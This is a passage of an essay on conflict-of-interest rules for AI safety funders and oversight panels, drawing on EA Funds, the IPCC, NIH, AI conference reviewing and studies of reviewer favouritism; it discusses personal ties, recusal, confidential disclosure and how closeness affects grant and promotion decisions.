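EA Funds' current requirements are harder to establish. According to its help page about a sister fund, *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, managers closely associated with a potential recipient must recuse themselves. But *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, a survey of organisations in the effective altruism movement, found that the EA Funds website repeatedly cited a conflict-of-interest policy without linking to it. In August 2026 EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) promised quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why, but did not give a rule on personal ties.

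The old fund's closure showed that conflicts over fees are much easier to deal with than conflicts over friendships. Its managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, to distribute mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had started. The platform waived its fees on that money to avoid any perception of a conflict, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). A reader welcomed the waiver but pointed out that the more important risk was bias in who received the grants, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

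### Funding and dating in the same circle

Another argument on the Forum concerned Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2022 grants to AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. A critic claimed that a close or intimate connection with the funder's employees greatly improved an organisation's chances of a grant, and seemed almost necessary. A commenter who had spent time in Berkeley answered that people in AI safety moved there to work near one another, then shared offices, friends and parties, and might end up dating a grantmaker unless they made a special effort to date outside the community. The commenter added that if Open Philanthropy refused to fund any organisation where a conflict was possible, many of its grantmakers could not date anyone in their social circle, because nearly everyone in it received the funder's money.

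That is a good argument against banning the grant, but not against recusal. An organisation can still apply if one grantmaker is dating its director, as long as a different grantmaker decides. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has enough staff that it should usually be able to find one. A fund with four part-time managers who all go to the same parties would have more trouble. The person from Berkeley also thought the underlying problem was that so many organisations had settled in one place and their staff had few friends outside the field. A recusal rule won't change that, though a funder could recruit reviewers who live elsewhere.

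There is also good reason to restrict some dating, because people might otherwise start or stay in a relationship to help their funding. *COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023) recommends that grantmakers not ask out or date anyone they have funded, at least until time has passed and one of them has changed roles. If a relationship does begin, or already existed, the funder should tell the other person that someone else will decide on their future applications. These restrictions protect the applicant as well as the donor's money, and the complaint about grantmakers' freedom to date doesn't account for the applicant.

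Wise was more relaxed about friends and housemates, and thought these ties called for disclosure but not recusal. Her list of ties to consider is wider than most, though, and includes landlords, tenants, past partners, people who owe the grantmaker money, and people the grantmaker has strong feelings about, perhaps after a long argument online.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* relies less on fixed categories. Every grant investigator keeps a list of relationships that might overlap with their work, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends how to handle each conflict, such as by telling the people approving the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw. The public summary doesn't mention housemates, former partners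 or landlords, though investigators must also list "any other interests" that could cause a conflict.

### What to declare and who should see it

Anyone who declares a personal tie also discloses information about another person, who has not agreed to fill in the form. Several readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft objected to publishing past relationships for this reason, fearing that applicants would not apply or would feel pressured to reveal something they later regretted. The fund did plan to show grantees its public write-ups before publication. One reader suggested that applicants could instead ask for a particular manager to be recused, so that there would be nothing to publish.

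Privacy was also one reason why Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, stopped publishing most of its relationship disclosures in 2017. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that some had unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees. The funder also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, but left a few, including those that people had already discussed elsewhere. The change made one reader of the 2020 draft trust the funder's work significantly less, because donors had no way to tell whether any given decision was unfairly biased.

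A body can avoid much of this trouble by collecting less information. To assign work, it needs to know which person or organisation a tie involves, how close the tie is, whether it is current or when it ended, and whether it involves shared money or housing. It rarely needs to know whether two people were lovers or best friends, why they separated, or what they did at a retreat. The 2020 draft mentioned drug use and partners' other partners, and some readers worried that donors would remember little else. A defender of the detail answered that romantic relationships lay behind more than half of the concrete abuses of power they had seen, and that vague policies had failed to deal with them. Both concerns are reasonable, so the body can publish broad categories and give its members a private guide with frank examples.

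Someone still has to hear the details in difficult cases. Wise suggested a person who works like a human resources officer, with whom a grantmaker could discuss a relationship privately. A reader of the 2020 draft described a similar practice in the Australian Public Service, where officials declare a conflict to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a record that is not public. In an AI oversight body, a confidential ethics officer could do this as follows:

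1. The member tells the officer about the tie and answers any questions.
2. The officer grades it as moderate or high and chooses a remedy.
3. The chair hears only the grade, the decision it affects and the remedy.
4. The officer keeps a dated note, which an investigator may read if someone later challenges the decision.

Members who want to withdraw should not have to explain why. Wise proposed that they only need to say they have a conflict. A member who wants to stay involved has to tell the officer enough to justify staying.

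Public notices of recusal can also reveal private relationships. If only romantic partners have to withdraw, everyone will know that a recusal means a romantic relationship. The 2020 draft generally kept recusals private. A body that prefers to publish them should require recusal for several kinds of tie and leave the reason out of the notice.

Habryka was wary of adding a board to oversee such cases, because in his experience extra boards slow down simple tasks and leave nobody accountable. One officer with clear authority would be less of a burden, and a small body could pay an outside lawyer to do this for a few hours a month. The officer should come from outside the members' social circle, so that members don't have to confide in a friend.

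### A test, with three invented cases

The rules above suggest a fairly simple test, which is stricter on housemates than the 2020 draft. The one-year limit for former partners comes from that draft and is a convention not based on research.

- If the decision cannot help or harm the other person, or an organisation they work for or partly own, the member has nothing to declare.
- If it can, the member withdraws when the other person is a current partner, a close relative, a partner from the past year, or a housemate with money at stake.
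- For any other tie, the member considers whether it would be unusually hard, or unusually satisfying, to decide against this person. If so, the member tells the ethics officer, who finds another reviewer or, if there is none, adds an independent check.
- If the tie is no closer than those most people in the field have with one another, the member carries on.

Suppose a grantmaker receives an application from a former partner. They lived together for two years and broke up eighteen months ago. Under the 2020 draft, the grantmaker could vote but would have to publish the relationship, which exposes both people's private lives and leaves the risk of bias in place. It would be better for the grantmaker to tell the officer that a close tie ended eighteen months ago, and for a colleague to decide. If the two had instead dated for a month ten years ago and now rarely thought about it, the grantmaker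 could handle the application.

**A housemate.** Suppose an evaluator assigns a tester to examine a new model, and the tester shares a four-person flat with an engineer who works for the developer and owns its shares. The tester should withdraw, because a bad result could cost the engineer money and the two will see each other at home that evening. Large houses may be different. One participant in the 2020 discussion, who had lived with more than 18 people and knew many of them less well than casual acquaintances, suggested a cut-off of about seven residents. A tester in a large house should still tell the officer, who can ask how well the tester and the engineer know each other.

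**A frequent co-host.** A panel member runs a monthly dinner for AI researchers with someone who manages safety policy at an AI company. The panel is about to assess that company's safety claims. Arbitrators need not disclose that they have organised a conference with a party's lawyer, but a monthly dinner involves much more contact and could easily pass the 2020 draft's four-hour threshold. The panel member should tell the officer. If the two discuss little beyond organising the dinners, the member can take part. If they have become close friends, another member should write the assessment.

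## Collecting declarations and separating interests from opinions: the IPCC

Members of oversight bodies often fail to mention a tie because nobody asked, so most of these bodies give them a form to fill in. Nearly everyone qualified to assess a contested subject already has a view on it, so whoever writes the form also has to decide how to treat opinions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has had a policy on both ties and opinions since 2011. The IPCC is a useful precedent for an AI panel because its authors are mostly volunteers who summarise research that could cost companies and governments a lot of money.

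### The disputes behind the policy

For more than two decades the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest rules for its chair or its authors. This became hard to defend in 2010, after critics found errors in its most recent assessment and questioned the outside roles of its chair, Rajendra Pachauri. Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), mentioned complaints that Pachauri advised energy companies and sat on their boards, and that some authors were reviewing their own research. The reviewers did not investigate these complaints because they considered that outside their mandate, but they recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports.

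The accountants KPMG examined Pachauri's finances and found no evidence that he had benefited personally from his advisory roles, according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Head Pachauri’s Financial Dealings Spotless, Review Concludes*. Grist's *IPCC’s Pachauri cleared of financial wrongdoing* quotes a Financial Times report that the companies had paid the nonprofit institute he ran, which had also commissioned KPMG. The finding answers the accusation that he enriched himself. But income for an organisation that someone runs is still an interest, and the IPCC's current form would require a chair to declare it if it was relevant to the work.

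The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and left the procedures and disclosure form for later. That same month it published a summary of its renewable energy report, with a press release that opened with the claim that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) traced the figure to a scenario that began as a Greenpeace report. The scenario's lead author, Sven Teske, worked for Greenpeace and was one of nine lead authors of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. Critics said that Greenpeace had dictated the headline.

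Carbon Brief thought the press release gave the scenario too much prominence, but found no evidence that Teske had influenced the release or the summary. A representative of Jamaica's state petroleum company was a lead author of the same chapter. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group responsible, defended the report that July in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. He pointed out that the chapter covered 164 scenarios, and that the whole team had chosen Teske's as one of four to analyse in depth. He also cited a US National Academy of Sciences rule that reviewing one's own work is not generally a conflict when that work is only part of a wider body of material.

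That is a good defence of including the scenario among the 164. It is less convincing for the choice of the four, because Edenhofer did not say whether Teske helped choose them. A note that Teske had recused himself would probably have ended the argument.

### What people have to declare

The IPCC (2011) policy, last amended in August 2024, applies to the Bureau (the elected officers who lead the panel's work), lead authors, review editors and the professional staff who support them. It does not apply to contributing authors, who supply material but do not control the text.

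The current form's thirteen questions cover jobs and consulting, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony, board seats and speaking fees. People must also state who pays for their IPCC travel. They can leave out broadly diversified funds that they do not control. A "yes" means that someone should look into the answer, not that the person has a conflict.

The questions about other people are weaker. One asks about people who share substantial interests with the author, and gives adult children, siblings and close colleagues as examples, but not spouses, partners or housemates. It also covers only people whom the report could harm, so an author could answer "no" about a brother who stood to gain from it, though a broader question at the end might prompt them to mention him. An AI panel's form should list partners and housemates, and ask about gains as well as losses.

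People decide for themselves which of their interests are significant and relevant enough to declare. The IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), a background paper by the group that drafted the policy, explains that asking people to declare all their assets would reveal more but would be intrusive and create more work. The paper also describes a compromise used by the World Health Organization, whose experts normally judge relevance themselves but must report everything connected with the tobacco industry over the previous four years. An AI panel could require the same for the few companies that build the most capable models.

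### Who reads the forms and what they can do

The procedure is as follows:

1. Authors submit their forms before starting work, and the officers of their working group assess them. Candidates for the Bureau submit theirs to a conflict-of-interest committee.
2. If the reviewers are concerned, they discuss the matter with the person and look for a remedy, such as selling an investment or recusal from certain discussions.
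3. If no remedy works, a candidate for the Bureau cannot stand for election. An author cannot take part unless the committee makes an exception.
4. Everyone reports changes once a year, and the reviewers assess them again.

The exception is for an author whose contribution is unique and whose conflict the IPCC can manage without harming the report. The committee must publish both the conflict and its reasons for letting the author stay. The exception is therefore much like a waiver, and the IPCC task group intended it partly to let experts from business stay involved. The group also noted that, under a similar American rule, it may be impossible to prove that nobody else in the world has the right qualifications. An AI panel could instead publish how many other experts it approached and why they were unsuitable or unavailable.

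### Interests and opinions

Paragraph 12 of the policy separates conflicts of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if they could secure a "direct and material gain" through the conclusions of an IPCC report. If they hold a strong view but do not stand to gain from it personally, they have a bias. The IPCC manages bias by appointing authors with different perspectives to the same team. This is sensible because colleagues can challenge a mistaken opinion with evidence, which would not remove a conflict such as a shareholding.

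The boundary between interests and opinions is less clear than paragraph 12 suggests. Paragraph 11 defines a conflict more broadly, as any current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. In 2010 one working group's interim guidance treated a lead author's seat on the board of an advocacy group as a conflict, even though such seats are often unpaid. The IPCC task group thought that extreme cases of bias "may graduate into a conflict of interest".

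In 2025 critics attacked the choice of Friederike Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, to help lead an IPCC chapter that covers extreme weather. Otto studies how much climate change has contributed to particular disasters, and *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author for linking disasters to global warming* (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, 2025) reports that plaintiffs have cited her work in lawsuits against oil companies. Otto replied that her IPCC role had nothing to do with litigation. None of the criticism the article describes identifies money she would gain from the chapter's conclusions, so under the wording of paragraph 12 it is a complaint about bias. The IPCC addresses bias by balancing its author teams, and Otto shares the role with two other coordinating lead authors.

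The other appointee was Mustafa Babiker, an economist who had worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for almost two decades, according to E&E News' *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*. When Saudi Arabia proposed an Aramco employee, opponents called it "political capture", Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*. The policy lists employment among the financial interests that people may need to declare. But work on one chapter is unlikely to change an employee's salary, so a reviewer could decide that there was no direct gain. The working groups identified no conflicts in their reports for 2025. An AI panel that copied paragraph 12 might therefore treat an AI company's employee as having a point of view rather than a conflict of interest. It would be safer for the panel's policy to state that a salary from a company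 it is assessing is always a conflict.

### Current interests and job applications

The IPCC's policy covers only current interests. These include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying for a job later. Interests that have ended do not count if they cannot reasonably affect what the person does now. By contrast, the World Health Organization asks for four years of employment history.

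The limit spares people from listing every job they have ever had, but it would work badly for AI. A researcher who left an AI company last month and sold all their shares might reasonably think they had nothing to declare. A panel member who hoped to join the company once the panel had finished its report would have no current interest until they applied. Many people in AI safety find jobs through friends, so the panel should also count informal talks with an employer, as the US National Academy of Sciences does. A cooling-off period could deal with recent employment.

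### When a career depends on one view

The IPCC's distinction makes some AI cases easy to decide. Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe has a bias, and so does someone who thinks such fears are baseless. A panel should appoint both and expect them to argue. Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest and should sell the shares or stay out of decisions that could affect their value.

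It is harder to classify someone whose career depends on one of those views being right. Paragraph 12 clears people who do not stand to gain from their opinions, but this person might. On the other hand, the gain may be too remote to be direct and material. A lot depends on what the person would lose if the panel disagreed with them:

- A tenured professor has warned about AI catastrophe for years. An adverse finding would be embarrassing, but the professor would keep the same job and salary. This is bias.
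- The director of a nonprofit that works to prevent such a catastrophe could lose donors if a respected panel found the risk negligible. A consultant who tells companies that the risk is exaggerated could lose clients if the panel found the opposite. Both have a material interest, though an indirect one. They should declare it, and neither should draft the panel's overall conclusion on the size of the risk.
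- A researcher has invented a safety test, and the panel is deciding whether to recommend it to governments. This is a conflict, because the panel is judging the researcher's own work and a recommendation could bring contracts or grants. The researcher can explain the test but should leave before the decision.

The director and the consultant don't fit either category well. Treating them as merely biased ignores their financial interest, but treating everyone in their position as conflicted would exclude much of the field, since most people who study AI risk full-time are paid by someone who thinks it matters.

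Balancing the panel would help only with interests that point in different directions. A safety researcher and an AI company's engineer may disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both could benefit from a finding that it will soon be extremely powerful. The finding could bring donations to the researcher's organisation and investment to the engineer's company. A panel split equally between the two groups would look balanced, yet nobody on it would gain from a finding that progress was slowing. The panel would also need members whose careers do not depend on AI, such as statisticians or specialists in the safety of other technologies.

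### A record of no conflicts

The committee has repeatedly found no conflicts of interest. In February 2026 it reviewed the annual updates of all 46 members of the Bureau and of a similar body for greenhouse gas inventories, and the IPCC (2026) reported that it found none. The working groups' annual reports, which cover the authors, also listed none. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental meetings, governments took note of the result.

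A review of the committee's first years (IPCC, 2016) describes similar earlier results in much more detail. The committee found no conflict in 45 forms in 2013. In 2015 it received forms from 87 election candidates and, after resolving what it called a few issues, again reported no conflict. Neither the 2016 review nor the 2026 report mentions any author staying under the exception.

At the time of the 2016 review, the form had only three questions, and many candidates answered "no" to all of them. The committee wrote to ask for more detail and checked some answers against candidates' CVs. It concluded that it had been judging conflicts on "very limited information". The longer current form is an improvement, although it still relies on people to report their own interests.

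The process can also do useful work that a count of zero doesn't include. One of the IPCC's co-chairs also represented her government in climate negotiations. The committee decided in 2014 that she had no conflict, but advised her not to negotiate on topics she handled for the IPCC. It had earlier arranged for senior officers to sit apart from their national delegations when governments approved reports. Both measures addressed apparent conflicts, but neither is included in the total. Some people with serious conflicts may also have sold their shares or declined nomination because they expected to have to fill in the form.

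How reassuring this result is depends mainly on how well the committee detects conflicts. Suppose five of the 46 members had a serious conflict. If the committee had a 50% chance of noticing each one, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. If it had a 10% chance, it would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a report of zero conflicts would be weak evidence that there were none. Outsiders can't tell which detection rate is closer to the truth, because the forms are confidential and the IPCC destroys them five years after the relevant assessment ends.

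The choice of reviewers is another reason for caution. The task group proposed a committee of five outside experts in conflicts of interest, appointed by the IPCC's two parent organisations. Governments instead chose the IPCC's own senior elected officers, then thirteen people, and two lawyers from the parent organisations. The officers therefore review one another's forms. Under the working method the IPCC (2012) approved, members must recuse themselves from their own cases and those of close associates, and at least one of the lawyers must be present. These safeguards are worthwhile, but anyone who challenges the committee's decision must appeal to the Bureau, to which the same officers belong.

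Insiders know the field and may recognise an important tie that a lawyer would miss. But they have to keep working with the people they review, and finding a conflict would embarrass the organisation they lead. In AI safety, where reviewers and members may also be friends, outsiders should be the majority on an oversight body.

An AI panel could make its results more informative without publishing anyone's declaration form. It could have an outsider check a random sample of the forms against company filings, patents and grant records, then report how many undeclared ties the check found. It could also publish the number of people who declared a tie, recused themselves or sold an investment. Publishing the declarations would let anyone check them, though it might affect how members give advice and how much readers trust that advice.

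## Excluding people with ties: what peer review gains and loses

The simplest way to deal with a declared conflict is to keep the person out of the decision. Research funders and scientific conferences routinely do this, and economists have used their records to measure how much connected reviewers distort decisions and how much they improve them. The results seem to depend a great deal on how close the connection is.

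### Recusal at the National Institutes of Health

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, panels of working scientists score most applications. Reviewers tell the official who runs their panel about possible conflicts, and the official decides what to do. For research grants, there are two degrees of recusal. A reviewer with an "out of the room" conflict can serve on the panel but can't read, discuss or score the application in question, and leaves while the others discuss it. An "out of the meeting" conflict, such as having a major role in an application or standing to gain money directly if it succeeds, keeps the reviewer off the panel. In contract reviews, any conflict keeps the reviewer off the panel.

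NIH treats a close relative's ties as the reviewer's own. An NIH notice that took effect in January 2013 defines close relatives as parents, spouses, domestic partners, sons and daughters. Siblings, housemates and close friends are covered only by a general rule about relationships that could make a reasonable person doubt the reviewer's impartiality.

Under a regulation published on GovInfo, when a member of a standing panel applies for a grant, a different panel must review the application. The rule is based on the assumption that people who meet regularly have a relationship and may not be objective about a colleague's work. An AI safety fund whose managers also apply to it for money has the same problem. Sending the applicant out of the room would not solve it, because the remaining managers are all the applicant's colleagues.

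The same regulation requires recusal even for an apparent conflict, unless the NIH Director grants a waiver. To grant one, the Director must find that the review would otherwise be difficult or impractical and that the reviewer's participation would not impair the review's integrity.

NIH does not normally treat reviewers as conflicted because they work in the same scientific area as an applicant, belong to the same research network, or share credit with the applicant on a paper with a very long list of authors. If it excluded reviewers for these ties, it would struggle to staff its more specialised panels.

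### How AI conferences check for conflicts

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main AI research conferences, handle far too many papers for an official to consider each reviewer's ties, so they rely on software. Every author and reviewer keeps a profile on OpenReview, the website that manages the reviews, and the software uses these profiles to keep people away from papers by those they are connected to. This year's NeurIPS rules (NeurIPS, 2026) resemble NIH's, with some important differences.

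| Tie between reviewer and applicant or author | NIH research grants | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Same institution, including secondary posts | Same institution in the past three years, including part-time consulting |
| Co-author | Professional relationship in the past three years, such as a joint paper or grant application | Joint original research in the past three years |
| Adviser or trainee | Past ten years | PhD adviser or student, with no time limit |
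| Family and friends | Close relatives count as the reviewer; general rule for others | Family or close personal relationship |
| Money | More than $10,000 in shares or fees in the past year | No separate category |
| Job interview | Current or recent interview at the applicant's institution | Not listed |

ICML (2026) has almost the same rules as NeurIPS. Authors there don't have to enter co-authors by hand if their joint papers already appear in their profiles.

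The software works well for ties that leave a public trace, such as a shared employer or a joint paper, as long as people keep their profiles up to date. It can't detect a marriage, a close friendship or a shared flat unless someone declares it. Since NeurIPS has no separate category for shares, a reviewer who left an AI company four years ago and still owns shares in it could review the company's papers without breaking any of the listed rules. Two researchers who depend on the same donor could also review each other's papers.

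Authors can also misuse the system by inventing a conflict with a reviewer they expect to be harsh. Both conferences may reject the papers of anyone who does this. They also let people disclose a sensitive tie only to the programme chairs, who can arrange a confidential inquiry if they doubt the claim.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Reviewers at large conferences commonly bid for the papers they would like to review, and the software that assigns papers takes their bids into account. Two researchers who secretly agree to help each other can each bid for the other's paper. If they have never worked together, their profiles will show no conflict to stop the software from assigning them each other's papers. NeurIPS acknowledges that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. It now threatens colluders with removal from the reviewing system, rejection of all their papers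 and a report to their employers. It is unclear how common collusion is, because undetected cases can't be counted.

One defence is to assign some papers at random. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Paper Assignments* (Jecmen et al., 2020) tested an algorithm for this on data from past conferences. It could limit a dishonest reviewer's chance of getting the desired paper to 50% while keeping over 90% of the best possible match between reviewers and papers, so some papers went to slightly less suitable reviewers. A grantmaker with a dozen qualified reviewers could similarly draw lots among them, but this would not help a fund where only one person understands the proposal.

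### What Danielle Li found at NIH

NIH lets reviewers judge work in their own area, although they may want that area to receive more money. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), by the economist Danielle Li, examines whether this helps or harms NIH's decisions. Li's 2013 draft of the paper uses data on 93,558 applications for NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. These grants average $1.7 million each, and many scientists cannot run a laboratory without one.

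Li measured intellectual closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. Co-authors, advisers and colleagues from the same institution had already left the room under NIH's rules, so the study can't show what would happen if they stayed.

A simple comparison would have been misleading, because good scientists get cited more and also write better applications. Li instead used the fact that some panel members serve four-year terms while others join temporarily when needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the long-term members have more influence, partly because they write the initial assessments of many more applications. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of long-term members. If the applicants were otherwise alike, any difference in their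 success came from having a more influential reviewer in their own area.

Li also needed to know how good each application was, including those that NIH rejected. Applicants for these grants usually have substantial early results, which they often publish whether or not they get the money. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientist published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted those papers' later citations. Few of those papers could have resulted from the grant, because the money takes months to arrive and journals take months to publish. As a check, Li compared funded and unfunded applications that had the same score but came under NIH institutes with different budgets. Their measured quality was about the same.

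The next step was to separate favouritism from better information. In simplified form, Li estimated this equation:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness) + other factors

If *c* is positive, applicants close to a reviewer do better whatever the quality of their work, which indicates favouritism. If *d* is positive, quality affects the result more when a reviewer is close to the applicant, which indicates that the reviewer can judge it better. Li calls the first effect bias, but "favouritism" is clearer here because a reviewer may gain when money goes to their own area.

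Suppose a panel should fund projects worth at least 60 points out of 100. A reviewer from another area may misjudge a project by up to 20 points, so they might support one worth 45 and reject one worth 75. A specialist misjudges by at most 5 points but supports any project in their own area that seems worth at least 55. The specialist will support some projects worth between 50 and 60 that should be rejected, but won't support one worth 45 or reject one worth 75. The panel may do better with the specialist despite the favouritism.

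NIH funded about 21.4% of the applications in the sample. Without adjustment, each additional long-term member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding. Controlling for the applicant's record reduced this to 1.5 points. When Li also controlled for the total number of reviewers who had cited the applicant, it fell to about 0.7 points, a relative increase of 3.1%. This is a small advantage, equal to the gain from improving an applicant's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

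Reviewers favoured their own areas but also judged work in them more accurately. The link between quality and success was over 50% stronger when at least one long-term member was close to the applicant. In the published version, an additional close member raised the chance of a fundable score by about 2 percentage points for applications that led to the most highly cited papers, but made no clear difference for the weakest quarter. If favouritism were the main effect, weak applications should have benefited too.

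Li estimated that if panels had treated close applicants as strangers, the quality of the research NIH supported, as measured by later papers and citations, would have fallen by 2 to 3%. Li therefore concludes that strict impartiality could make decisions worse. Reviewers who know nothing about an area have no favourites in it, but they also fund more of the wrong projects. In the published paper, Li concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

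The caution is appropriate because citations come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If a whole field pays too much attention to well-known researchers, it will cite them too often, and favouring them will look like good judgement. Li recognises this problem, which would make the study underestimate favouritism. Comparing long-term and temporary members reduces it but can't show whether a field as a whole values the right work.

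Favouritism can also do harm that no study of submitted applications would detect. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might be put off by a clubby field and never enter it. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* also quotes Li's concern that researchers who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their work and applications. In AI safety, where newcomers already worry that they need to live in Berkeley and know the right people, this discouragement could matter more than a few percentage points in grant quality.

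### Closer ties in Spanish universities

Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues studied the kinds of ties that NIH excludes. Academics in Spain who wanted promotion had to pass a centralised evaluation, and the authorities chose the committee members by lot. Two equally good candidates could therefore have different chances just because the lottery put one candidate's former adviser on the committee. The Spanish evidence is unusually convincing because candidates could not choose a friendly committee.

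*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) found that candidates were significantly more likely to succeed if they knew an evaluator. A 2012 version estimated that having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped as much as one standard deviation more research output. If output followed a bell curve, that would lift an average candidate above about five-sixths of the field. A weaker tie, such as an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's doctoral thesis committee, had about a quarter of the effect.

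The later careers of the successful candidates help to explain why ties mattered. In another draft from 2012, Zinovyeva and Bagues reported that candidates promoted with a weak tie went on to be more productive than other promoted candidates. The evaluators had apparently known of strengths that were not obvious from their records. Candidates promoted with a strong tie had worse research records than other successful candidates both before and after promotion, so committees seem to have lowered the standard for them. In the published paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues conclude that favouritism outweighs better information when the evaluator is the candidate's PhD adviser, colleague or co-author.

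Research output is only part of what makes a good professor, so a former adviser might have known that a candidate was an excellent teacher. Even so, it would be a coincidence if hidden talents were common among candidates with strong ties for reasons unrelated to the lottery.

*Promotion through Connections* (2017) uses a different method and gives a more mixed answer. It estimates the effects of favouritism and evaluators' private knowledge from data available at the time of the decision, rather than from later performance. Private knowledge sometimes leads an evaluator to promote a connected candidate who looks weak on paper or reject one who looks strong, so decisions about connected candidates become harder to predict from their records. Favouritism only makes promotion more likely. The paper finds evidence of both effects in academic promotions in Spain and Italy and in political promotions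 in China.

Li's results and the Spanish evidence together suggest that NIH excludes roughly the right reviewers. It excludes advisers, colleagues and co-authors, whose involvement seems to have harmed decisions in Spain, and keeps reviewers who merely know an applicant's work. The exact periods of three and ten years are more arbitrary, because neither study compared different cut-offs.

### Reviewers who are harder on their own area

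Intellectual closeness to a reviewer can also hurt an applicant. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they noticed faults that others missed. Li had also considered that reviewers might mark down competitors, although on average the NIH panels favoured close applicants.

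The random assignment is an advantage over Li's study, but a single competition at one university is a much smaller test than thirteen years of national funding. Both results may be correct, because an NIH panel discusses applications in a meeting, where a specialist can argue for their area, whereas someone scoring a proposal alone has nobody to persuade. A specialist's presence on an AI oversight body could therefore disadvantage an applicant or a company, so the declaration form should cover rivalries as well as friendships.

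Distant connections can also matter. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, analysed reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE. They measured how many steps of co-authorship separated each reviewer from the authors. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. On a four-point scale, reviewers scored papers about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were. The pattern continued among people too far apart to have much reason to do each other favours, which suggests that reviewers and authors shared views about what makes good research.

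In AI safety, two researchers who have never met may have learned the same assumptions from the same fellowship or online forum. No recusal rule could remove that effect without excluding almost everyone. Because this is a bias and not a conflict of interest, the remedy is to choose a mix of reviewers, as the IPCC does. A grantmaker considering a proposal about catastrophic risk might include one reviewer who works on the safety of existing products.

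### Where AI oversight differs

Grantmaking is the part of AI oversight that most resembles NIH peer review. A funder that excluded everyone who had cited or built on an applicant's work would probably make worse grants. But neither Li's study nor the Spanish one supports letting an applicant's housemate, partner or recent co-author decide on the grant. Neither measured the effect of living with an applicant, though housemates are unlikely to be more impartial than former PhD advisers.

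A small panel loses more information than a large one when a member is recused. The average NIH meeting had about thirty reviewers, two of whom had cited the average applicant. If one left the room, the panel still had plenty of people who could follow the discussion. The Long-Term Future Fund usually had only one or two managers who understood a given application, so it would lose far more information if one of them withdrew.

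EA Funds' interim policy tried to keep a recused manager's information available by letting colleagues consult them. In Li's theoretical model, the reviewer has no vote and influences the committee only through advice, yet favouritism still affects which projects get money. Taking away someone's vote may therefore achieve little if everyone else follows their recommendation. It would be safer to ask the recused person for facts that others can check, such as whether anyone has repeated an experiment or how much computing time the project needs. Someone else can then decide whether the project deserves a grant.

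Some mistakes by evaluators of AI models are more harmful than others. NIH can compare reviewers by the average quality of the research they support, since a poor grant mostly wastes money that another scientist could have used. But wrongly clearing a dangerous model could harm the public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous. A tester with friends at the companies misses 4 of the 10 and raises 2 false alarms, making 6 mistakes. A less knowledgeable tester with no ties misses 3 and raises 10 false alarms, making 13 mistakes. The first tester is more accurate overall, but the second is the better choice if missing a dangerous model does more than eight times as much harm as a false alarm. An average like Li's 2 to 3% doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake, so it could not show which tester is the better choice.

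People harmed by a biased review may not know that there is anything to object to. Vollaard and van Ours's *Bias in Expert Product Reviews* describes a long-running product test in the food industry whose reviewer was affiliated with one producer. Only insiders knew this, so customers had no reason to treat that producer's ratings differently. Rejected NIH applicants at least know that they lost and can apply again, but someone harmed by an unsafe AI model may never learn who tested it, let alone whether the tester had a friend at the company.

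Later quality is also much harder to measure in AI safety. Li could count citations, and Zinovyeva and Bagues could count publications. If an evaluator clears a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, or it may have been dangerous and the company was lucky. Citations are a poor measure of quality even for AI safety grants, because the people who cite the work often belong to the same small community as those who funded it. A grant to an advocacy group might produce no papers.

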